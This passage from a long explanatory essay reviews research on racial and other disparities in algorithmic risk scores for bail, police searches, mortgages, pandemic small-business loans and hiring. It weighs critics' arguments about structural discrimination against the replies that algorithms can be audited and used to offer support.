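The figures for replacing judges with the algorithm depend on an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues still found gains when they tried more pessimistic estimates, and the lenient-judge comparison also suggested gains. But the gains are simulated, because no court let the algorithm decide these cases.

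### Equally risky defendants

A lower crime rate doesn't show whether the algorithm treats equally risky people alike. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) examined whether New York's judges do so, using 595,186 cases from almost the same period. Among cases from the same court and time, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Some of that gap could reflect different risks of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

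To separate the two, they needed the average risk in each group, including people whom judges had jailed. They imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone, and estimated the misconduct rate that judge would see. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of Black defendants see misconduct rates of 34%, 37% and 40%, extending the line gives an estimate of 43% for the whole group. The actual estimates were 43.6% for Black defendants and 34.6% for white defendants.

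The rest is arithmetic. If a judge releases a share $\pi$ of a group, a share $m$ of those released commit misconduct, and the group's average risk is $\mu$, then

$$\text{release rate if the person would commit misconduct} = \frac{\pi m}{\mu},$$

$$\text{release rate if the person would not} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{1-\mu}.$$

In the invented example, a judge who releases 70% of Black defendants releases 55% of those who would commit misconduct and 81% of those who would not. Comparing the 55% and 81% with the judge's corresponding rates for white defendants gives the racial gap in release rates among defendants who would behave the same way.

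Across the city, this gap was 4.2 points, or 62% of the original 6.8-point gap. At least 87% of judges contributed to it. Arnold and colleagues found evidence both of racial bias and of judges using race to predict risk. The gap was larger among stricter judges and among those who saw fewer Black defendants.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) then used the same cases to test an algorithm modelled on that of Kleinberg and colleagues. When the algorithm, which had no information on race, released 73% of defendants, as the judges did, it recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants who would behave alike if released, the gap was 7.9 points, almost twice the judges' figure. A simpler model, similar to a widely used bail score, had a gap of 6.7 points.

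Their published estimates also imply where the gap lies:

| Would the defendant commit misconduct if released? | White defendants recommended for release | Black defendants recommended for release |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 49% |
| No | 85% | 83% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. Most of the inequality was therefore extra leniency towards white defendants who would have missed court or been arrested again. That is still unequal treatment, but it is less harmful than jailing many more Black defendants who would have come to court and not been arrested again.

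The results are compatible with the gains Kleinberg and colleagues reported, because an algorithm can predict who will miss court better than judges do and still treat equally risky people more unequally. An official who adopts it unchanged would have to weigh the better predictions against the greater inequality. The label also remains a problem. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the true gaps for both judges and the algorithm are probably larger than these estimates.

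### Removing the gap from the features

The algorithm's gap comes from features such as past convictions, which can differ by race even among people who pose the same risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, showed that for a linear score the total gap is

$$\Delta = \sum_k \Gamma_k \beta_k ,$$

where $\Gamma_k$ is the racial difference in feature $k$ among people with the same misconduct potential, and $\beta_k$ is the weight the model puts on it. If Black defendants have on average 0.4 more past convictions than equally risky white defendants, and each conviction adds three points to the score, this feature adds 1.2 points to the gap.

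To correct this, they subtract the 0.4 from every Black defendant's count and adjust every other feature in the same way before fitting the model. In New York, a conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The corrected model removed that difference and reduced mean squared error by 12.1%.

Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from also correcting for selective labels, so it doesn't show that equal scores alone improve accuracy. The results are also simulated. The method adjusts each person's data by race, so a court might consider it intentional discrimination.

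### Biased searches and three possible labels

Judges chose which defendants entered the algorithm's training data, but their bias does not necessarily explain its gap, because biased selection can push predictions in the opposite direction. Rambachan and Roth (2019) showed this in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, using police searches as their main example.

Imagine that police stop 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians. In each group, 100 behave very suspiciously and 40% of them carry contraband, 300 behave slightly suspiciously and 10% carry it, and 600 seem ordinary and 1% carry it. Officers search white people only if they behave very suspiciously, but search Black people for slightly suspicious behaviour too. The data include race but not behaviour. A model's scores then depend on what it learns to predict:

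| Label and training data | Score for white people | Score for Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband found, using only people whom officers searched | 40% | 17.5% |
| Officer searched the person, using everyone stopped | 10% | 40% |
| Officer searched the person and found contraband, using everyone stopped | 4% | 7% |
| True share carrying contraband | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The model in the first row scores Black people lower because officers searched them on weaker suspicion and so found contraband less often. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The second model learns the officers' habits and inherits their bias. The third also inherits their bias, because it counts everyone the officers didn't search as innocent.

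Their general result for the first model is

$$E[Y \mid \text{searched}] = \mu + E[U \mid U \ge c - \tau - \mu].$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the person carries contraband and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ is the true rate among people with the same recorded features. $U$ is the person's risk, judged by everything the officer sees, minus $\mu$. The officer normally searches when the risk reaches $c$, but lowers this threshold by $\tau$ for one group. A larger $\tau$ adds people who seem less suspicious to the data, which lowers both the average $U$ among those searched and the group's score.

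The same reasoning applies when prejudice keeps people out of the data. If a manager hires Black applicants only when they seem exceptional, the Black employees on file will perform unusually well, and a model trained on their performance will favour Black applicants. Likewise, if judges need more reassurance before releasing Black defendants, those they release will be safer than average. So the judges' prejudice in choosing whom to release probably doesn't explain the algorithm's racial gap in New York.

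Bias reversal requires several conditions. The decision-maker must apply a different threshold to one group and use informative details that are missing from the data. The model must predict the outcome itself and be trained only on people whose outcome was observed. Bias reversal also fails unless the outcome is recorded fairly, which is not the case if officers plant evidence on Black suspects or ignore what they find on white ones. If the model is not given race, the effect can go in either direction, unless other features reveal race well enough to substitute for it.

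Many systems don't meet these conditions. In a police database, unrecorded crime counts as no crime, as in the third row, and St George's trained its program on assessors' decisions, as in the second row. Reversal isn't necessarily fair, since the first model would send officers after white people who are no more likely to carry contraband.

Rambachan and Roth tested their predictions on more than 350,000 real searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme. They removed selected searches to create datasets with different amounts of bias, and all three models behaved as predicted. Because they created the bias themselves, the test confirms that the mathematics works with realistic data but doesn't show how New York's officers discriminated.

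Search records can also provide evidence about the officers. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) treats a group as facing a lower standard of suspicion if police search its members more often and find contraband less often. Black pedestrians in the example meet both criteria. Their search rate is 40%, compared with 10% for the comparison group, and police find contraband in 17.5% of those searches, compared with 40%.

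### Mortgages with and without a loan officer

In lending, researchers can compare companies that deal with borrowers online with those that rely more on loan officers. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines American mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These government-backed institutions take on the credit risk and charge lenders a fee based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The fee is the same for two borrowers with the same figures, so the risk of default can't justify charging one of them a higher rate.

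Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than white borrowers with equivalent risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. The gaps were similar at online and other lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Online lenders had smaller gaps on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) from 2009 to 2015, and on refinanced FHA loans in 2018 and 2019.

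This result is more cautious than that of the 2019 working paper, in which Bartlett and colleagues reported that algorithms discriminated less in pricing and that online lenders did not discriminate in approvals. An algorithm designed to maximize profit can produce a price gap without any prejudice. It may charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, who may disproportionately be Black or Latino.

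Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo objected to measuring discrimination by interest rates alone, because borrowers can pay more upfront for a lower rate. In their data on federally insured mortgages, differences in upfront payments offset the racial gaps in rates, and lenders offered all groups the same options. The mortgage evidence therefore doesn't establish a large advantage for either people or algorithms.

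### Automated loans during the pandemic

The evidence for automation is stronger in a setting where lenders did not have to predict default. In 2020 the US government created the Paycheck Protection Program, which fully guaranteed loans to small businesses. A fixed formula based on payroll set the size of each loan, but private lenders decided which businesses to serve, and many received far more applications than they could handle.

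In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) estimated the race of business owners from their names and locations. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans from highly automated online lenders, 6.2% of those from the four largest banks and 3.3% of those from small banks. Online lenders made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses.

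Such figures could reflect where people applied, so Howell and colleagues also studied smaller banks that automated their processing during the programme. The share of these banks' loans that went to Black-owned businesses started at 4.4% and rose by six percentage points relative to similar banks. Automation made small loans cheaper to process and helped banks reach areas without branches, but the share still rose by 4.3 points after accounting for loan size and the location and type of business.

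Another test used about 280,000 loan applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, had sent almost at random to conventional and online lenders. Applicants couldn't choose which. Black-owned businesses were 3.9 percentage points less likely than other businesses to get a loan at conventional lenders, but there was no gap at online lenders. Black-owned businesses whose applications went to conventional lenders were also more likely to get no loan at all.

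Automation had a greater benefit in places with more anti-Black prejudice, measured partly by internet searches and attitude tests. This supports the idea that automation left staff less room to discriminate. One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, which processes documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. Other economists have found more signs of fraud in online lenders' pandemic loans, but Howell and colleagues concluded that fraud could not fully explain the racial pattern.

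These gains were measured in real lending, while the gains in bail were simulated. But the software mostly checked documents and payrolls and didn't predict who would repay, so the study provides little evidence about credit scores trained on unequal financial histories.

### Judges who keep the final say

American courts normally give judges algorithms' scores as advice. The benefits that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated would appear only if judges followed good advice and recognised bad advice, and neither is certain.

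A recommendation can influence judges even when it adds no information, as happened in Kentucky. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reports that the state's bail score ran from 0 to 24, with 0–5 counting as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges already saw the scores before June 2011, when they also began receiving a recommendation to be lenient if the score was below a cut-off.

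*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases on either side of the cut-off before and after the change. The recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, since a judge who followed it had an excuse if a released defendant committed a crime. In a 2019 draft on the same reform, Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

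Elections also seem to affect how judges respond to algorithmic advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where officials introduced a risk score partly to reduce the prison population. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the total number of people imprisoned did not fall, and they detected no gain in public safety. In the earlier working paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

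Judges probably departed from the score deliberately in some cases. Young people tend to score as high risk, but many judges consider youth a reason for mercy. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the biggest change was that people under 23 were imprisoned more often relative to older defendants, and racial disparities might have increased slightly. A judge who overrides the score for a 19-year-old may have an objective other than reducing reoffending, but the override would be counted as a mistake in a comparison based only on reoffending.

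In bail, the evidence on overrides is less favourable to judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. When they overrode its advice, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. Ashesh Rambachan's estimate for New York points in the same direction, with at least 20% of judges making systematic mistakes about misconduct risk, as reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

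A risk score can also change how judges treat affluent and poor defendants. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges sentenced hypothetical defendants. Adding a risk estimate reduced the chance of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poor ones. The size of the effect may differ in court, but the result shows that a score can reverse a disparity through how people interpret it.

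### Randomised trials of a bail score

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, officials randomly gave judges the Public Safety Assessment, a common American bail score, or withheld it. This avoided most of the uncertainty about why some judges see a score and others don't. A judge made the final decision in every case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analyzed preliminary data, found that the score had little overall effect on decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences. It also found signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it classed as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

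Imai and colleagues later found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that the recommendations did not make decisions to require cash bail more accurate. They also estimated that the score alone would generally have done worse than the judge, and that it recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

The Wisconsin result may differ from the simulated gains in New York because the algorithms were very different. The Public Safety Assessment, used in Wisconsin, adds points for a short list of factors, while Kleinberg and colleagues used a flexible model fitted to hundreds of thousands of local cases. The judges may also have differed in skill. The Wisconsin result is a good reason not to assume that any formula will beat a judge, but it doesn't rule out that a better one could. The study directly measured only the effect of showing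 the score to the judge, since the score never decided a case alone.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research on judges, concludes that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Doctors who reviewed the care-management scores also made little difference to the racial mix of patients, so adding a human reviewer doesn't reliably correct for a biased label.

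A newer randomised trial, in Utah, may help to explain when judges improve on a score. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the trial to compare a judge alone, a judge with the Public Safety Assessment and the assessment alone. The researchers have all the information available to the judges, including the written statements in which police justify an arrest, so they can account for details that are normally missing from the data and that might give a judge good reason to ignore the score.

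## The argument that algorithms extend structural discrimination, and the replies

A randomised trial like the one in Dane County, Wisconsin, can show whether judges decide better with a bail score than without one. Many critics think this comparison is too narrow, because a court could replace a judge's prejudiced guess with a more accurate score and still jail mostly poor and Black defendants. No single author sets out their whole argument, but several books and articles supply its premises:

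1. Algorithms learn from records kept by institutions that treated groups unequally. Barocas and Selbst argue that algorithms can inherit earlier decision-makers' prejudices in this way.
2. Training rewards an algorithm for reproducing the patterns in those records. The law professor Sandra Mayson made this the centre of *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019).
3. Institutions renew the inequality when they act on the scores. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil described such loops in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016).
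4. A score looks neutral, which makes its effects harder to contest. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019), in *Race After Technology*, and the internet scholar Safiya Noble, in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), both argue this.
5. Institutions choose to predict the conduct of the poor and not their own. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality*, documented the first half of this claim, and critics of bail scores added the second.

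If all five are true, algorithms extend structural discrimination even when nobody who builds or uses them is prejudiced. The premises are mostly empirical, and whether they hold can vary from system to system. To conclude that the institutions act wrongly, the critics also need the moral premise that an institution should not add to a disadvantage that earlier injustice produced, even if its predictions are accurate. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this a duty to avoid compounding injustice. A lender could accept all the facts and still reject the duty, arguing that it did not cause the borrower's poverty and that the public should pay to repair it.

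### Unequal records and faithful learning

The premise about records is true of arrests, medical bills and credit files, but not of every label. A laboratory measurement of blood oxygen, for example, doesn't depend on how a hospital has treated the patient's racial group.

Mayson distinguishes two reasons why crime records can be unequal. Police may record a larger share of one group's offences, which distorts the data, or poverty and exclusion may have led to more robberies in one neighbourhood, so that an accurate record shows a real difference that injustice helped to cause. Better measurement would correct only the first problem. Mayson compares prediction, by people as well as algorithms, to a mirror held up to the past. A judge who gives weight to previous convictions relies on the same unequal history as a risk score, so the premises about records and training are no reason to prefer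 the judge.

Developers often try to solve the problem by deleting race or sex from the features. In *Algorithms, policing, and race*, Ugwudike calls the belief that this removes racial bias the "bias elimination fallacy". Amazon's experience with a recruitment tool supports Ugwudike's point, although the bias in that case concerned sex. *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021) recounts that Amazon began building the tool in 2014 and left out applicants' identity characteristics. The training data covered ten years of employment at a company where most workers were men, and the tool gave lower scores to people who had attended a women's college or joined a women's organisation. Amazon tried to correct this, but the tool kept detecting other signs of gender, and the company eventually retired it.

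The US housing department once proposed to protect housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected traits nor close proxies for them. Xiang (2022) notes that a large body of research had shown this approach does little to prevent bias. The department dropped the proposal from its final rule.

However, training rewards a model for matching a particular label, and somebody chooses that label. Chung's *Racism In, Racism Out* quotes O'Neil's description of models as "opinions embedded in mathematics". Choosing a different label can produce a fairer ranking from the same institution's files, as happened when researchers replaced medical costs with chronic conditions. Rambachan and Roth also showed that biased selection can sometimes raise a disfavoured group's predictions. The premise about training is usually right for a given label, but it doesn't show that an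 unequal institution can build only unequal algorithms.

### Whether scores renew the inequality

Ugwudike supports the claim about renewal with the two best-known studies of patrol software. Both studies simulated the feedback loop and used the same drug records from Oakland, so they are weaker evidence than they may seem. In Plainfield, officers rarely responded to PredPol's predictions, so there may have been hardly any feedback loop.

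Decisions based on algorithms can also perpetuate inequality through their effects on people's lives, without passing through the training data. A defendant who spends weeks in jail may lose a job or a home, which makes them more likely to offend later. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, cites research in which pretrial detention prevented crime while it lasted but increased it afterwards, with no net reduction. A refused loan can do similar damage to a credit history. The premise is most convincing in cases like these, where the penalty worsens what the score measures. It is much less convincing when an algorithm recommends a patrol in the wrong place and the police don't carry it out.

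### The appearance of neutrality

Benjamin calls the combination of old inequalities and new technology "the New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South until the 1960s. Discriminatory automation can seem neutral or even benevolent next to the open racism of that period. Benjamin begins the book by recalling police helicopters over her childhood neighbourhood in Los Angeles. People there knew that the police were watching them, whereas monitoring through data is harder to notice.

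Noble makes a related argument about search engines. Google searches for "black girls" once returned pornography among the top results. Noble argues that people trust such rankings as they might trust a library, even though an advertising company produces them.

An unfair score can also be difficult to challenge in court. Barocas and Selbst argue that because the discrimination is usually unintentional, its source can be unusually hard to identify or to explain to a judge. In a blog post on their article, O'Neil (2014) concluded that existing law was not equipped to deal with such discrimination. Mary Louis's experience fits this account, since the company that rejected her rental application told her it could not override the score.

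But a neutral appearance doesn't always give a score authority. Judges in Virginia and Kentucky often departed from what scores recommended, and in Wisconsin a score had little overall effect on their decisions. A person's prejudice is also hard to contest. A landlord who dislikes an applicant's name can reject the applicant and give another reason or none, leaving no formula for a court to examine.

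### Whose conduct institutions predict

Jacobin's *The High-Tech Poorhouse* (2018) lists the three public systems Eubanks studied: Indiana's automated process for deciding who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), a Los Angeles system for matching homeless people with services, and a model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts the risk of child abuse and neglect. Eubanks calls such tools "more evolution than revolution" because they continue a punitive approach to managing poverty that dates from the poorhouses of the 1820s.

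The three cases support different parts of the argument. Indiana's system mainly automated eligibility rules, so it shows how a state can use software to withhold help, but not how an algorithm learns prejudice. Allegheny County's model is closer to the systems in the first two premises. It draws on public records, which include families that use a county drug clinic but may omit those that pay for private treatment.

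The claim that institutions predict the conduct of the poor is too broad. Credit scores cover people of all incomes, and welfare agencies predict the conduct of poor people partly because those are the people they serve. Some institutions also examine themselves. A few American police departments, for example, have tried models that predict which officers are likely to be involved in misconduct.

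Even so, the choice of an algorithm's target can matter a great deal. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap came from audits of people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. In simulations, an algorithm that concentrated on wrongly claimed credits tended to audit Black taxpayers more often, while one that searched for the largest total of unpaid tax did not.

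Chelsea Barabas and colleagues have urged researchers to "study up", meaning to examine people who hold power. *Fairness Deconstructed* (2021) describes how they built a risk score for judges from the little data they could find. Privacy protections made data on judges hard to get, while the equivalent data on defendants are widely available. This difference in access is better evidence for the premise than the number of tools aimed at poor people, because it can't be explained by the kind of service an agency provides.

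### One vendor, 156 employers

Critics also worry about scale, because one prejudiced manager affects the applicants to one firm, but many firms may buy their screening software from the same vendor. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined this with records from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants by how they play online games. The records covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

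For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The label reflected whom the employer had already hired and kept, much as the label at St George's reflected whom its assessors had favoured. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. About 42% of applications were not recommended, and a human recruiter was unlikely to consider them further.

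US regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to decide which hiring procedures to scrutinize. A procedure fails if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and adjusted for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and these received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people.

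Pooling can hide such differences because they cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.20 |
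| Finance | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,100 of 2,000 | 0.91 |

An auditor who saw only the last row would approve a tool that shuts many Black applicants out of the better-paid job. The company said it adjusted every model to prevent such disparities, so its pre-release tests may not have represented the people who later applied.

The study also found that the same people were rejected repeatedly. If employers decided independently, and position $j$ recommended a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance of rejection from all $k$ positions would be

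$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k).$$

If each position independently rejected 42% of its applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them. The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten. In a few cases, two employers used the same model, so applying to the second gave the applicant no new chance.

Applying more widely would reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and each applicant received recommendations from at least 52. But when they simulated applications to plausible combinations of jobs, people needed 25 applications to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

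Repeated rejection isn't necessarily unfair, since good recruiters who assess the same weak candidate should often agree. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability. They compared their results with those of an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections did follow the pattern expected from independent decisions. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which removed the main reason for employers to agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection came from sharing a vendor.

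The evidence of racial disparity is stronger, although only about 40% of applicants reported their race. It still doesn't show that the tool made hiring worse, because the study had no record of how these employers would have chosen without the software. Stanford HAI's summary nonetheless states that such tools "increase racial bias".

### The reply that algorithms make discrimination easier to find

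The hiring study also supports the other side, because nobody could have tested 1,746 human recruiters so thoroughly. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of prejudice may lie, or may not know the real reason for a decision. An auditor can't ask the manager to repeat 10,000 decisions with one fact changed, but can easily run an algorithm that way, even when its code is too complicated to read.

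They distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which produces the screener from data. With access to both, an auditor can trace a disparity to a particular human choice. Suppose a data-entry firm's algorithm recommends 60% of men and 45% of women. The auditor finds that it was trained to predict hours at the desk, which favours people with fewer duties at home, and retrains it to predict the amount of data entered. The gap falls from 15 points to nine. Adding information that the firm had not bothered to collect, such as experience gained in part-time work, reduces it to five. The rest may come from disadvantages outside the firm. A court would then know how much of the gap the firm's own choices had produced.

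An algorithm can sometimes correct for other people's prejudice too. Suppose teachers write less favourable references for Black students than for equally able white students. An algorithm given applicants' race can learn that Black students earn better university grades than their references suggest, and raise its predictions for them. It can't make this adjustment without data on race, and Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that discrimination law may forbid using race this way.

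This is a strong reply to the premise about contesting scores, and the St George's case supports it, since Collier exposed the program by running it. But the reply holds only if developers are required to store the training data and the algorithm and make them available for examination, a condition Kleinberg and colleagues themselves emphasise. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

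Outsiders seldom have that access. Northpointe kept its calculation secret, and PredPol's forecasts became public only through an unsecured server. The company behind the hiring data was unusually open, yet Bommasani and colleagues had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They want legislators to consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU already does for very large online platforms. Even mandatory audits can miss disparities if they use the wrong unit of analysis. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but its official example appears to merge data from different positions and employers, and this kind of merging hid the disparities at pymetrics.

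Even with full access, an auditor who discovers that a developer used arrests as the label can't learn from the arrest records how many offences the police missed. The correction for biased references works only because university grades provide a second, fairer measure. If professors graded with the same prejudice, comparing the references with the grades wouldn't reveal the bias.

### Forecasts that punish and forecasts that help

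Another reply is that accurate forecasts can be useful even though the world is unequal. If a model shows that people in one district face a high risk of arrest because they lack work and housing, a government could send job advisers there. Mayson argues that a risk score can't justify punishment by itself, because blame depends on what someone has done, not on what may happen. Officials should not use the score to justify coercion at all unless the data fairly represent serious crime. Even then, they should normally respond to risk with support, and detain only the few people who pose an acute threat.

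Changing the response to a high score changes who suffers from the tool's mistakes. Among Broward County defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored as higher risk. If a high score leads to detention, these errors seriously harm Black defendants. If it leads to an offer of housing, the people wrongly flagged receive help they may not have needed. But the people wrongly scored as low risk miss out, and COMPAS made that error more often with white defendants. Green presents support as an escape from the impossibility theorem. Support makes the unequal errors less harmful, but the theorem still applies, and it could matter again if there were too little housing for everyone who needed it.

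A helpful purpose does not guarantee a fair score either. The care-management algorithm chose patients for extra nursing, but it still passed over sicker Black patients because it used cost as its label. A programme that promises support can also end up punishing people instead. Mayson warns of "focused deterrence", a policing strategy that offers social services to people at high risk of involvement in violence and threatens them with harsher penalties if they offend. In practice the services have tended to disappear, and early evidence from Chicago suggested that they were not provided there.

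More hopefully, some programmes use risk predictions to offer support. A federal court programme in Philadelphia accepts only people with a medium or high risk of violent reoffending after prison, and its judges ask how they can help. Allegheny County, whose child-abuse score can lead to an investigation, also uses a predictive model to offer voluntary support to parents of newborn babies. Both models draw on similar public records, but families can decline the support. Still, Mayson acknowledges that there is very little evidence about which supportive or restrictive measures reduce serious crime by individuals.

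### Repair, redirect or refuse

Those who defend prediction mostly want better labels, stored records and regular audits. This approach has produced the best measured result, the large fall in bias after a developer changed the care-management algorithm's label. It works when someone has an independent measure of the true outcome and agrees with the institution's goal. It can't help a critic who thinks a court should jail fewer people, however accurately the court chooses them.

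Green argues that officials should first ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether their decisions make it worse. If so, they should try to reduce the underlying inequality or soften the consequences of an unfavourable decision, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. Some states, for example, use algorithms to clear old criminal records automatically. This approach addresses causes that an audit does not, but governments would have to do far more, and a company that sells screening software could do little of it.

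*Algorithmic Reparation* proposes algorithms that deliberately direct resources to groups that institutions have deprived. It rejects the assumption that society is already a fair contest, which it attributes to most fairness methods. An American lender or employer that followed this proposal by treating applicants differently by race would probably face a claim of intentional discrimination.

Other critics want institutions to stop building some systems. In August 2018 more than 100 civil rights organisations declared that courts should not use risk scores before trial, and *Fairness Deconstructed* concludes that such scores are unethical. Mayson objects that if a court drops the score, the judge will still guess who is dangerous, probably with at least as much racial inequality and less chance that anyone will notice it. The evidence on judges makes this a reasonable worry, though the Wisconsin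 trial suggests that judges don't always do worse.

Mayson's objection has less force if the court stops considering detention as well as risk scores. Green reports that several places stopped seeking pretrial detention for minor and non-violent charges without any observed rise in reoffending. Nobody has to predict risk for a defendant whom the court will release anyway. Refusing to use an algorithm is harder to defend when an institution must ration something useful. A hospital with 50 places on a nursing programme and 5,000 sick patients has to choose among them, and without an algorithm it will rely on a doctor's judgement, a waiting list or a lottery.

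An early version of the mortgage research found that algorithmic lenders discriminated about 40% less in pricing than face-to-face lenders did, although the published version was more cautious. Chung, writing for the campaign group Public Citizen, replies that less discrimination is not enough and that the aim should be none. That aim is hard to dispute, but borrowers who need a mortgage this year must choose among existing lenders, and banning the less discriminatory ones would leave them with lenders that discriminate more.
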